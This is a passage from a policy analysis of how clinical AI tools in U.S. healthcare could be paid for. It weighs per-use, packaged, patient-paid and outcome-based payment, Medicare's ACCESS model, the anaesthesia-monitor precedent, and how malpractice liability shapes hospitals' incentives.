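In 2025, CMS had enough hospital claims to calculate ordinary outpatient rates for several software services. According to MedPAC, those rates would have been substantially lower than the costs that manufacturers reported, which is a reason to doubt the reported costs. Manufacturers may have overstated their prices, or hospitals' billing records may capture subscriptions badly, but the gap alone doesn't show which. Private insurers' rates don't help much either. Jain and colleagues cite a claims analysis in which private insurers paid about 2.8 times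 as much as Medicare for the same AI test for diabetic eye disease.

Packaging spares CMS from having to find the right price, because each hospital negotiates its own. Vendors also have room to lower their prices, because serving one more hospital costs them very little. The hospital in the basic example will buy the tool once its total cost falls from $200,000 to $100,000. Suppose that, of the $200,000, the licence costs $140,000 and staff time costs $60,000. The vendor can then win the sale by cutting the licence to $40,000, which it should prefer to no sale.

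This works less well for tools that nobody has built yet. If 300 such hospitals each pay $40,000, the vendor receives $12 million a year and won't build a product that needs $20 million a year to develop and maintain. Yet the tool would bring $300 million in benefits across those hospitals, for $20 million in development and $18 million in staff time. Pressure on prices can therefore spread an existing tool while discouraging investment in the next one. It also doesn't reduce the cost of staff time. If staff time alone cost more than $100,000, the hospital would refuse the software even if it were free.

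### Paying twice to find a lung nodule

Another objection to separate payment is that Medicare may already be paying for the work. Reading a chest CT scan includes looking for lung nodules, which are small spots that can be early cancers. The radiologist Lauren Nicola told Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, "CMS already pays us to find lung nodules". On this view, Medicare would pay twice for the same work if it added a fee for software that finds nodules.

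Medicare pays separately for some software that analyses nodules. Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic gives a nodule a risk score, which helps a physician decide whether to refer the patient to a lung specialist. In 2022, when a hospital billed for the score with a new CT scan, CMS included it in the payment for the scan. CMS began paying for the score separately in 2023, and the 2024 rate was $650. MedPAC explains that CMS switched to separate payment for a group of such products partly because they cost more than the scans they accompanied.

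The distinction between finding a nodule and scoring it is reasonable for billing but has an awkward effect on safety. Software that helps radiologists miss fewer nodules earns nothing extra because it improves a service Medicare already buys, while software that produces a new measurement can earn hundreds of dollars per use. Developers who respond to this will focus on new measurements, even where fewer missed nodules would do patients more good.

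The strength of the duplication argument depends on what the software does for the radiologist. If it shortens the reading, Medicare is paying for time the radiologist no longer spends, and a second fee would make this worse. MedPAC mentions the option of adjusting payment according to how much clinician time a product saves. If the reading takes just as long but the radiologist misses fewer nodules, the patient gets a more accurate reading than the existing fee usually buys. Medicare is arguably entitled to that accuracy already, but the fee is the same whether or not the radiologist misses a nodule, so it gives nobody a financial reason to buy the software.

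### What a hospital's decision reveals

Mehrotra told Palmer that if a health system judges from published studies or its own experience that a tool is worth buying, others should take that as a sign of value, because the system is spending its own money. If it declines, he said, that is "also a strong signal that maybe this tool does not add enough value".

Leaving the cost with hospitals has some merit, because a hospital that has tried a product knows how often its alerts were wrong and whether the radiologists ended up ignoring them. CMS is unlikely to learn as much from a vendor's application, and a hospital that must pay for the product has a reason to act on what it knows.

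But a hospital acts on its own share of the benefit. Let a be that share, B the total benefit and C the tool's cost. With no payment per use, subsidy or penalty, the hospital buys when aB ≥ C, so the total benefit has to reach C/a. If the tool costs $200,000 and each error prevented is worth $50,000 in all, it has to prevent at least 4/a errors before the hospital will buy it.

| Share of the benefit that the hospital keeps | Total yearly benefit needed before it buys | Errors the tool must prevent each year |
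|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000,000 | 40 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | 20 |
| 50% | $400,000 | 8 |
| 100% | $200,000 | 4 |

The tool in the example prevents 20 errors, so a hospital would buy it only if it kept at least a fifth of the benefit. The hospital in the example keeps a tenth, so it would pay at most a tenth of the tool's total value. Patients and insurers get the rest of the benefit but have no part in the decision.

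A hospital's decision to buy a safety tool is more informative about the tool's value than a refusal, though Mehrotra treats the two as similarly informative. If a hospital that keeps a tenth of the benefit buys the tool because of the errors it prevents, the total benefit must be at least $2,000,000, which is strong evidence of value. If the hospital refuses, the benefit could be anything below $2,000,000, so the tool may be worthless or worth several times its price. The value of a refusal as evidence therefore depends on the share of an error's cost that real hospitals bear.

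A hospital's purchase of an AI tool also doesn't always show that the tool helps patients, because the hospital may gain in ways that have little to do with their health. Some large academic medical centres now use AI to search existing scans for conditions that nobody was looking for. NYU Langone is testing CT scans for signs of osteoporosis, and Emory Healthcare is developing software that checks ordinary mammograms for calcium in the breast arteries, a sign of cardiovascular risk. Hari Trivedi of Emory told Palmer that such screening benefits everybody. Patients learn of a risk earlier, insurers may avoid later hospital stays, and the health system earns revenue from follow-up care.

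Hospitals can earn that revenue whether or not the follow-up helps patients. Suppose a tool prevents no harm but sends 500 patients a year to appointments that each bring the hospital $500 in profit. The hospital earns $250,000, so it will be willing to pay $200,000 for the software. Jain and colleagues write that the lack of suitable payment models has already led to a preference for AI with financial benefits over AI with clinical benefits. However, health systems typically run the screening programmes as research into whether patients do better, which a purchase alone can't show.

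A hospital's willingness to pay is a better guide to the value of the kind of AI Mehrotra most wants, which would let clinicians treat more patients well at a lower cost. The hospital keeps most of what it saves on its own labour, so its judgement of software that shortens a radiologist's day deserves more weight than its judgement of software that prevents a patient's stroke after discharge.

### When the patient pays

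If neither the insurer nor the hospital will pay, a provider can charge the patient. RadNet does this for AI mammogram readings, which about half of its patients buy. Palmer reports that the company charges $40 per reading and performs about 1.6 million mammograms a year. Its chief executive, Howard Berger, said the programme makes a profit.

Other products cost more. At the start of 2026, a few radiology centres were charging around $90 for an AI check for calcium in the breast arteries. Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer, was about to be piloted at a price of $199 at a Boston hospital.

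Charging patients has one advantage over leaving the decision to the hospital, because the patient receives much of the benefit. In the basic example, patients gain $600,000 from 10,000 scans, or $60 a scan on average. At $40 a scan, the tool would be a fair purchase for most of them if they could judge it. If half accepted, the fees would come to $200,000 and cover the cost of the tool. The hospital would also keep its savings on those scans, about $50,000, so it would have a reason to buy the tool.

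The other half of the patients would go without the software. If errors are spread evenly, leaving them out forgoes $500,000 in benefits and saves almost nothing, because the hospital has already paid for the software and could run it on their scans for little more than some staff time. A fee for each reading is therefore a wasteful way to pay for it.

At a radiology conference, Sarah Friedewald, who heads academic breast imaging at Mass General Brigham, objected that the self-pay model is unfair because it lets women who can afford it have a more accurate reading. She called for billing codes so that insurers would pay. Greg Sorensen, RadNet's chief science officer, said the company's physicians had not wanted to charge patients and would have preferred insurers to pay from the start.

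Sorensen's reply explains why RadNet charges a fee, but not why every woman should pay the same one. An extra reading costs the company very little, so it could waive the fee for women with low incomes and would mainly lose payments from those who would have paid the $40 anyway. How unfair the present arrangement is depends on which women decline the reading. An overall acceptance rate of one half could mean that poorer women are going without, or that women of all incomes doubt the reading is worth $40.

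Even without separate payment by insurers, an imaging centre could give every woman who came to it the same reading by absorbing the cost, although centres that could not afford the software would still offer none. Friedewald's objection also depends on the AI reading being better. If it makes no difference to their health, women who decline it save $40 a year without losing anything.

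## The case for paying for results

A woman who pays RadNet $40 for an AI reading pays the same whether or not the software finds a cancer that the radiologist missed. Medicare's per-use payments have the same flaw. Outcome-based payment instead depends on a measured result, such as controlled blood pressure or fewer complications, so a buyer earns less if its AI tool does nothing.

Parikh and Helmchen proposed in 2022 that insurers pay for medical AI by outcome instead of by volume. They also suggested temporary payments for new products and advance market commitments, in which a payer promises to buy a product before anyone has built it. Several designs under discussion in 2026 follow these proposals. Their main advocates are PHTI, CMS, and the researchers Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe, who made their case in the January 2026 issue of *Health Affairs*.

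### Why pay for outcomes

Kottilil and Navathe start from the premise that prices based on a clinician's time and skill suit AI poorly. In his interview with Penn LDI, Navathe compared AI with prescription drugs. Once a company has developed a drug, another dose costs little to make, so the price reflects research costs and what buyers will pay. Unlike a drug, an AI product can change after Medicare has priced it, so a fixed rate may no longer match what the product does for patients' health. Navathe concludes that AI products need to meet a standard of clinical benefit.

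PHTI is more worried about total spending. If AI shortens each visit and the fee stays the same, clinicians can see more patients and insurers' bills rise. AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes, may already have had a similar effect. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, describes figures from a later PHTI report. After one introduction of a scribe, visits billed at the highest level of complexity rose by 5% and those at the next level by 7%. Each doctor billed an average of $1,004 more a month. Some of the increase may be for work that doctors had always done but not written down. Even so, insurers paid more, and the billing figures do not show that patients were healthier.

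PHTI therefore wants payment for AI to be "deflationary", meaning that the long-term cost of caring for a population should fall while outcomes stay the same or improve. The tool in the basic example passes this test because it costs $200,000 and saves the hospital and insurers a combined $400,000. If it saved insurers nothing but still brought patients better health worth $600,000, it would add $100,000 to the cost of care and fail the test, even though it would be worth far more than its price. Applied strictly, the test would exclude some of the safety tools that most need outside money.

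CMS set out its own plans in an eight-page roadmap in November 2026. According to Bettelheim, the agency proposes outcome-based payment for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. It wants AI to meet a "better than today" standard, which compares the software with the care patients now get, delays and avoidable errors included. CMS also wants to test new payment arrangements with states in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The roadmap indicates a policy direction but does not set payment rates.

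### How the money could follow the result

Shared savings is the most familiar design. An insurer estimates what a group of patients would normally cost in a year, and if they cost less, it gives the provider part of the difference. Medicare has such contracts with accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for the total cost of their patients' care. An ACO can buy software, hire nurses or do anything else that keeps patients well, and the contract doesn't require it to show which of these worked.

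An insurer can also set a full price in advance, pay part of it during the year and hold back the rest until the results are known. PHTI mentions clawbacks as an alternative, in which the insurer pays the full price at once and recovers some of it if the results are poor. Holding money back is easier to enforce, but the provider has to cover its costs in the meantime.

Rates that fall as use grows address a different problem, which is that each additional use of software costs the developer little. PHTI wants rates to start high enough to attract developers and early buyers, then drop as use spreads and evidence accumulates. The developer in the earlier example has fixed costs of $20 million and a cost of 10 cents per use. At a flat $21, ten million uses would cost payers $210 million. At $21 for the first million uses and $3 after that, they would pay $48 million, still more than twice the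 developer's total cost of $21 million. The risk is that a better product arrives after the rate has dropped and has to recover its development costs at $3 per use.

A falling payment rate depends on results only if the payer also reviews the evidence. Medicare can do this through a policy called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for a promising but unproven service only when patients take part in an approved trial or registry. It then uses the findings to decide on lasting coverage. Navathe told Penn LDI that this may be the only current way for CMS to consider clinical effectiveness. CMS has used it infrequently because it is complex to administer and slow to produce a decision. Navathe thinks Congress may have to give the agency new powers.

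These designs all need a product that already exists, but an advance market commitment can reward one that has yet to be built. The payer specifies what the product must achieve and promises a price for a certain number of uses, and any developer that meets the specification can claim the money. Donors have used this design to encourage vaccine development and supply. It would suit the tool that needed $20 million a year when hospitals would pay only $12 million. Promising the missing $8 million a year would secure benefits of $300 million, and payers would owe nothing if every developer failed. The hard part is writing the specification, because developers will build whatever passes it, and a standard written today may be too easy in two years.

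### What each design does to the example

If insurers share half of their $300,000 saving in the basic example, the hospital receives $150,000. With its own saving of $100,000, the hospital is $50,000 ahead after paying for the tool. Insurers keep the other $150,000. If the tool prevents nothing, insurers pay nothing because they have no saving to share.

This assumes every insurer has agreed to share the saving. If sharing contracts cover only 40% of the saving, the hospital receives $60,000 and loses $40,000 overall. It breaks even when they cover two-thirds.

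Even with full coverage, the hospital cannot be sure that the tool will work. It gains $250,000 in savings and payments if the tool works and nothing if it doesn't, but pays $200,000 in both cases. It breaks even on average only if the tool has an 80% chance of working. Society would break even at 20%, because a 20% chance of $1,000,000 in benefits is worth the tool's $200,000 price. Sharing half the savings would keep the hospital from buying useless tools, but would also discourage it from buying many promising ones.

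Other designs divide the risk differently. The table assumes that every insurer takes part.

| Payment | Hospital, if the tool works | Hospital, if it prevents nothing | Insurers, if it works | Insurers, if it prevents nothing | Chance of working at which the hospital breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of insurers' savings | +$50,000 | −$200,000 | +$150,000 | $0 | 80% |
| $20 a scan, half held back until errors fall | +$100,000 | −$100,000 | +$100,000 | −$100,000 | 50% |
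| $45,000 for each error prevented | +$800,000 | −$200,000 | −$600,000 | $0 | 20% |

The $45,000 is the part of each error's $50,000 cost that falls on patients and insurers. Paying it to the hospital makes the hospital's break-even point the same as society's, since the hospital then receives the tool's full value. But insurers would pay out $900,000 to save $300,000, because their payments would also cover the benefit to patients' health. They would have to raise premiums to do that, and the payments would fail PHTI's deflationary test.

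The hospital might pass some of the risk to the vendor by asking for a refund if errors don't fall. A vendor with hundreds of customers can bear a few failures more easily than one hospital. Both sides would then have to agree on whether the tool caused a change in errors. PHTI warns that such disputes make contracts complex and can tie a customer to one vendor.

### The ACCESS model

CMS is already testing outcome-based payment on a large scale through Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS), a voluntary ten-year experiment that began on 5 July 2026. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the experiment will test whether paying for outcomes can improve health and reduce Medicare's overall costs. At a launch event in September, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get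 more activity".

*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS had accepted 160 organisations, including specialist practices that see patients mainly online, makers of wearable devices, and app developers. All must enrol as Medicare providers or suppliers and appoint a physician to oversee care. ACCESS doesn't require them to use AI, but PHTI expects the low rates to push them towards it.

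CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* lists the most a participant can earn for each patient. The amounts apply until the end of 2027.

| Track | Examples of conditions | First year | Each follow-on year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease | $420 | $210 |
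| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Patients normally owe 20% of these amounts, though participants may waive it. For a patient in the early track, Medicare's share of the $360 is $288. CMS pays half of that at $24 a month over six months and holds back the other $144 until after the year ends.

A participant earns the full amount only if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them. A patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 160 must bring it down to 145, although the clinical goal is below 130. The same patient must also lose 5% of their weight, or finish below the threshold for obesity without gaining more than 5%. People with high cholesterol or prediabetes have further targets. A patient counts as a failure if they miss any target or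 if the participant loses touch with them. In the behavioural health track, a patient who starts with a high score on a standard depression questionnaire must lower it by five points.

If fewer than half succeed, CMS cuts the payment. It makes a separate cut when patients get too much overlapping care for the same condition from other Medicare providers. According to JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model*, the penalty for poor results can take away no more than half of the full payment.

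This limit matters because software is cheap to run. A participant that spends $100 a year on each patient in the early track would still receive $144 per patient from Medicare if none of them improved. CMS can expel participants that fail to meet its standards, so a useless service shouldn't be able to continue indefinitely, but its first year could be profitable.

A participant also earns nothing extra for exceeding the 50% threshold. With 1,000 patients, it earns as much for 500 successes as for 900. CMS plans to raise the threshold over time. It also plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which may attract patients to organisations with better results.

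A more serious weakness is that CMS compares each patient with their own starting point. Blood pressure goes up and down, and people are more likely to seek help when it is high, so some would improve without any treatment. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, describes a trial of automated text messages reminding patients to check their blood pressure. Clinicians changed the medication of patients with high readings more often than in the control group, but after six months there was no significant difference in blood pressure control, which nobody could have known without a control group. PHTI says that payers should measure AI against what would have happened without it. CMS could make that comparison when it evaluates ACCESS as a whole, but the payments don't depend on it.

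Setting targets by a patient's starting point gives participants less reason to avoid people whose blood pressure is far from normal. But as McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out, the payment is the same for easy and difficult patients, so participants may still prefer the easy ones.

On 15 September 2026, before any patient had completed a year, CMS announced that it would extend the ACCESS model to more conditions. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that four tracks will open in spring 2027, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. CMS will also lengthen the payment period for musculoskeletal pain. According to PHTI, private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to align with a similar payment structure by 2028.

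### Why ACCESS does little for hospitals

ACCESS pays for managing chronic conditions, so it doesn't solve the wrong-pocket problem for a hospital that buys software to read scans. Its rules also make it unattractive to most hospitals. While a patient is enrolled, a participant and its affiliates cannot bill traditional Medicare for anything else they do for that patient. A hospital that earned $360 for managing someone's blood pressure would have to give up payment for that person's scans and operations. PHTI expects ACCESS to speed up the use of AI mainly among new companies outside the traditional system.

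Existing practices can still take part indirectly. A doctor who refers a patient to a participant and reviews the participant's updates can charge Medicare about $30 a review, up to roughly $100 a year, according to Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked*. A patient in the early track could therefore cost Medicare up to about $460 in the first year, and ACCESS has to prevent at least that much other spending before Medicare saves money.

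ACOs get a better deal for now. CMS expects ACCESS payments not to affect its calculations of ACOs' spending in 2026 and 2027, so an ACO that refers a patient can share in any savings from better blood pressure without the cost of the ACCESS service counting against it. CMS will include the payments from 2028, and ACOs will then have more reason to ask whether the service is worth its price.

Bettelheim reports that the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. PHTI gives reasons to expect trouble there. Outcome-based payment needs a measurable result that can be traced to a particular treatment. Primary care patients often have several conditions and see several providers, so it is hard to say who or what made them better.

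### Which tool made the difference?

The same difficulty arises for a single tool inside a hospital, and PHTI counts it among the main weaknesses of existing outcome-based contracts. Suppose the 10,000 patients in the basic example cost their insurers $10,000 each a year, or $100 million in total. The $300,000 that the tool saves is 0.3% of that. A bad flu season or a few very expensive patients could change spending by more than this, so neither the hospital nor the insurers could see the saving in their accounts.

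This is a smaller problem for shared savings than it may seem. If the contract pays the hospital half of any reduction, the tool raises the hospital's income by $150,000 on average, even in years when other costs hide the effect. Nobody has to prove where the saving came from. But the hospital has to decide whether to renew the licence, and it can't tell from its accounts whether the tool is one of those that work. It may also get nothing if the contract pays only for savings above a minimum.

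Changing how people work also costs money. PHTI lists new staff roles, retraining, and rules for when the AI may act without a clinician. If these changes cost the hospital in the example another $60,000 in the first year, its $50,000 gain from shared savings becomes a $10,000 loss. They cost about the same whether the contracts cover all of the patients or 40% of them.

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, ran into both problems with a programme for high blood pressure. Patients measured their blood pressure at home, and staff without clinical licences, supervised by pharmacists, guided them through treatment steps set by an algorithm. PHTI describes the results as promising but says the programme was hard to expand, partly because it required investment and had no lasting source of funding.

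PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with ACO contracts as evidence that better incentives are not enough. Only a third had adopted digital health technology for what PHTI calls a "high-priority, pervasive chronic condition", and they used it to complement traditional care, not to replace it. The condition was opioid use disorder and the survey appeared in 2023, so it is weak evidence about AI for blood pressure or for reading scans. The one-third figure also doesn't show that ACO contracts fail to encourage adoption, since that would require a comparison with similar organisations that don't have them. A former ACO executive at PHTI's workshop explained the problem more directly, saying that clinicians resisted changing how they worked even when the incentives favoured it.

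Measuring results also costs money. Barr (2026) argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that many practices and health systems lack the systems they need to succeed under outcome-based contracts, and that this is a significant reason for the contracts' mixed results. One official told an industry event that the government didn't want "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting", according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. But it is harder to base payment on results when providers report less.

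### Rare errors

High blood pressure suits outcome-based payment unusually well because every patient has a reading at the start and another at the end. A tool that prevents a rare error has no comparable measurement, because most patients would have been fine without it and nobody can identify the few it saved.

A small hospital that does 1,000 scans a year might normally expect four serious errors. A tool that works would cut the expected number to two. If errors occur independently, the hospital would still have two or fewer in about one year in four with a useless tool, by luck, and four or more in about one year in seven with a tool that works. One year's count is therefore a poor guide to whether the tool works.

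Luck also distorts the payments. Suppose insurers pay $45,000 for each error below the expected four and charge nothing when there are more. A hospital that buys no tool would still collect an average of about $35,000 a year, because its errors would sometimes fall below four by chance. Insurers could remove this windfall by charging $45,000 for each error above four. The hospital's payments would then be right on average, but a year with seven errors would cost it $135,000, and few small hospitals would agree to that.

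Hospitals also have some control over how many errors are recorded. A missed fracture is counted only if somebody later notices it, so a hospital that earns money for having few errors has a reason not to look. A tool that finds old mistakes could raise a hospital's error count even though it makes patients safer.

Combining results across hospitals solves much of the statistical problem. In a trial with 100 such hospitals, the 50 without the tool would expect 200 errors and the 50 with it would expect 100, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Independent reviewers could check the scans in both groups by the same method, which would reduce the incentive to overlook errors. This is the strongest argument for using coverage with evidence development to pay for safety tools. Medicare would use the combined result to decide whether to cover the tool and how much to pay, then pay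 each hospital per use.

The drawback of this solution is that a hospital's payment would no longer depend on its own results. A hospital whose radiologists ignored every alert would earn as much per scan as one whose radiologists acted on them.

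## The case for requiring safety tools or subsidising them

Payment per use, packaged payment and payment for results all leave a hospital free to turn down a tool that would lose it money. But building codes and professional standards require hospitals to have fire sprinklers and sterile instruments regardless of the financial return. Some safety tools should arguably be required in the same way. If a tool reliably prevents serious errors, patients should not have to wait for a business case before they benefit from it.

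On this view, courts, insurers and professional bodies can make it expensive to let errors happen, or taxpayers can help buy the tool. The most direct version is a legal mandate, which would make the hospital in the basic example buy the tool and lose $100,000 a year. CMS isn't moving toward a mandate. Bettelheim reports that the administration was careful not to mandate AI in its November roadmap.

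### How anaesthesia got its monitors

Anaesthesia in the 1980s is the best precedent for requiring safety tools. If an anaesthetised patient's breathing tube slips or comes loose, brain damage can follow within minutes. Two devices could give early warning. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

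Hospitals had weak reasons to buy safety tools. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, described cost containment as a major obstacle to buying modern equipment. Accidents were also so rare at any one hospital that doctors and administrators lost interest in them.

Insurers had better information because they collected claims from many hospitals. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* used insurance data to estimate about 1.5 paid claims for every 10,000 anaesthetics. At that rate, an operating room with 1,000 operations a year would have a paid claim roughly every seven years. But the anaesthetist and the hospital together paid $69,429 a year in premiums for that room.

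*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) covered 1,541 closed malpractice claims, of which 522 involved breathing problems. The patient died or suffered brain damage in 85% of those 522 claims, and the median payment was $200,000. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the injuries.

Harvard was the first to require minimum monitoring during anaesthesia. Its hospitals insured themselves against malpractice through their own company, which asked whether major anaesthesia accidents were preventable, according to Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*. A committee of anaesthetists then wrote minimum monitoring standards and made them mandatory at nine teaching hospitals. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the committee had expected resistance and met none. Self-insurance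 eased the wrong-pocket problem because money saved on claims stayed within the Harvard system.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986, and nearly all American anaesthetists came to follow them. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions other influences besides money: a 1982 television documentary about deaths under anaesthesia and the arrival of well-designed oximeters.

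Insurers elsewhere then began to reward monitoring. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes a 1987 agreement in Massachusetts, where a state-controlled insurer offered discounts of 15% to 20% to anaesthetists who used both devices where appropriate and followed the ASA standards. It also lowered the risk rating used to set their premiums, and in July 1988 their basic premium fell from $24,268 to $20,210. With a 20% discount as well, an anaesthetist paid about $16,170, a third less than before. A similar discount in Texas rose from 6% to 25%, and an insurer in Louisiana required oximeters and gave a 20% discount in return.

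The effect of these discounts on monitor purchases is hard to estimate. Harvard's insurer cut its rating for anaesthesia in 1987 (APSF, *Good News and Bad News on Safety*, 1987), after the Harvard standards were already in force. Malpractice costs prompted the standards, but most of the discounts came later and partly rewarded doctors for what their profession already expected. A Colorado insurer issued voluntary safety guidelines without offering a discount, and claims fell there too.

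The discounts also had a wrong-pocket problem, because they went to the anaesthetist while the hospital usually bought the equipment. APSF's *Patient Safety At The ASA* mentions anaesthesia staff asking how to persuade the people who controlled their hospitals' equipment budgets.

### Did the monitors save lives?

The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received six more in the second half of 1987, none of them against an anaesthetist in the programme, and only two from January 1988 to February 1990. Patients often file claims a year or more after an injury, and anaesthetists had only just agreed to use the monitors when claims fell, so the monitors are unlikely to explain all of the fall.

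Harvard's own figures point the same way, but they are weak evidence. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter by Islam and Auerbach in a review of safety practices, reports 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in more than a million cases at the nine hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985, but with so few accidents, the difference was not statistically significant.

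Randomised trials of pulse oximetry found no clear benefit to patients. The largest assigned 20,802 surgical patients to care with or without oximetry. Staff with oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen, but the same number of patients died in hospital in each group, and complications occurred in 10% of the oximetry group and 9.4% of the other. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients and concluded that oximetry detects low oxygen, but found no evidence that it changes how patients fare after anaesthesia.

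Even the largest trial was too small to show whether oximetry prevents rare, serious injuries. If preventable injuries of this kind happen about 1.5 times in 10,000 anaesthetics, as the insurance data suggested, the trial would have included about three of them, or one or two in each group. Each group also had around 1,000 patients with other complications, so the results would not have revealed the benefit even if oximetry had prevented every serious injury. The trial does give reason to doubt that oximetry noticeably reduces ordinary complications.

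Deaths from anaesthesia fell sharply in these years. Some anaesthetists credit the monitors, while others give as much credit to safer drugs and better training. Islam and Auerbach note that the ASA standards took effect with only speculative evidence of benefit. They add that later researchers probably could not study patients without basic monitoring, since it had become the standard of care.

Liability and professional standards can spread a safety technology through a whole specialty without any separate payment. The evidence that this saved lives is much weaker. Anyone who wants to copy the method for clinical AI should be uneasy about the order of events, because a requirement removes the comparison group and the trial therefore has to come first. If the tool works, though, waiting for a trial delays the benefit to patients.

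A badly chosen requirement can also do harm. Islam and Auerbach cite an intensive care study in which a monitor alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment. Staff who hear that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Software that flags scans could have the same effect.

AI standards could copy one good feature of the ASA standards. These require staff to continually evaluate the patient's oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature, and then list ways to do this. A radiology standard could require a second reading of certain scans and let the hospital choose between software and another radiologist. This would avoid locking hospitals into a product that is outdated two years later.

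### Overruling the software, following it, or not having it

In an American malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. Courts judge competent care largely by what doctors customarily do. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few precedents for how AI affects such cases in a field like radiology.

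Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used two invented lawsuits to test how mock jurors judge a radiologist who wrongly overrules AI software. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% did in the cancer case. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had agreed with the radiologist. They were also more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

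Mock jurors do not see a real patient, and many real claims never reach a jury. But doctors may respond to the fear of a verdict as much as to its likelihood. Bernstein worries that they will order follow-up scans they consider unnecessary, to be safe. Suppose the tool in the basic example raises 500 false alarms a year and each leads to a $400 scan. If insurers pay for the scans, they lose $200,000 of the $300,000 the tool saves them.

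A doctor who follows the software's mistaken advice can also be held liable. Developers' contracts can leave both the final decision and the legal risk to the doctor. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports an Alabama case over a patient's death in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

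A hospital that never buys the tool usually faces the least risk of being held liable, because doing without it is customary as long as most hospitals do so. Courts occasionally reject a custom. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs had none. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, though the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed that decision in medicine.

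Malpractice law does little to encourage hospitals to buy a new safety tool. A hospital risks hardly any liability by going without the tool when no other hospital has it, though it may face serious liability once all the others do. Professional standards matter because they can change what counts as competent care before most hospitals have bought the tool.

### What a lawsuit is worth to the hospital

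In the basic example, the tool prevents 20 errors a year, and the hospital loses $100,000 by buying it. Suppose one in ten of those errors would have led to a claim costing the hospital $75,000. The tool then prevents two claims, saving $150,000, and the hospital gains $50,000. If only one error in fifty would have led to a claim, the tool saves an average of $30,000 a year in claims and the hospital still loses $70,000. The hospital breaks even if one error in fifteen would have led to a claim.

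The best-known estimate of the real rate is well below that. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, compared more than 30,000 hospital records from New York with the state's malpractice claims and estimated that only about 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim. At that rate the hospital would avoid $22,500 a year, and each claim would have to cost it about $333,000 before the tool paid for itself. The records date from 1984, and the rate may be higher for the most serious errors, because severe injuries are more likely to end in court than minor ones. On the other hand, many errors that a tool prevents would not count as negligence.

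Insurance weakens the incentive further. A self-insured hospital saves money as soon as it avoids a claim, but one that pays a fixed premium saves nothing until its insurer lowers the premium, which is why the Massachusetts agreement mattered.

Buying the tool could even raise a hospital's liability, because the software records every warning that a doctor dismissed. Suppose the hospital used to make 40 errors a year, and one in fifty led to a $75,000 claim, for an average annual liability of $60,000. The tool halves the errors to 20, including 10 in which the radiologist overruled its warning. If those 10 lead to claims at the old rate, the hospital's liability falls to $30,000. If they lead to claims at five times the old rate, then even though the hospital harms half as many patients, its liability rises to $90,000.

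The rate for overruled warnings would have to more than triple before the tool left the hospital worse off. Jurors' reactions alone probably wouldn't raise it that much. But a recorded warning also makes a case easier to prove, so lawyers may take on patients they would once have turned away.

### The proposed liability shield

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Where doctors have to use a particular product, the AMA would hold hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

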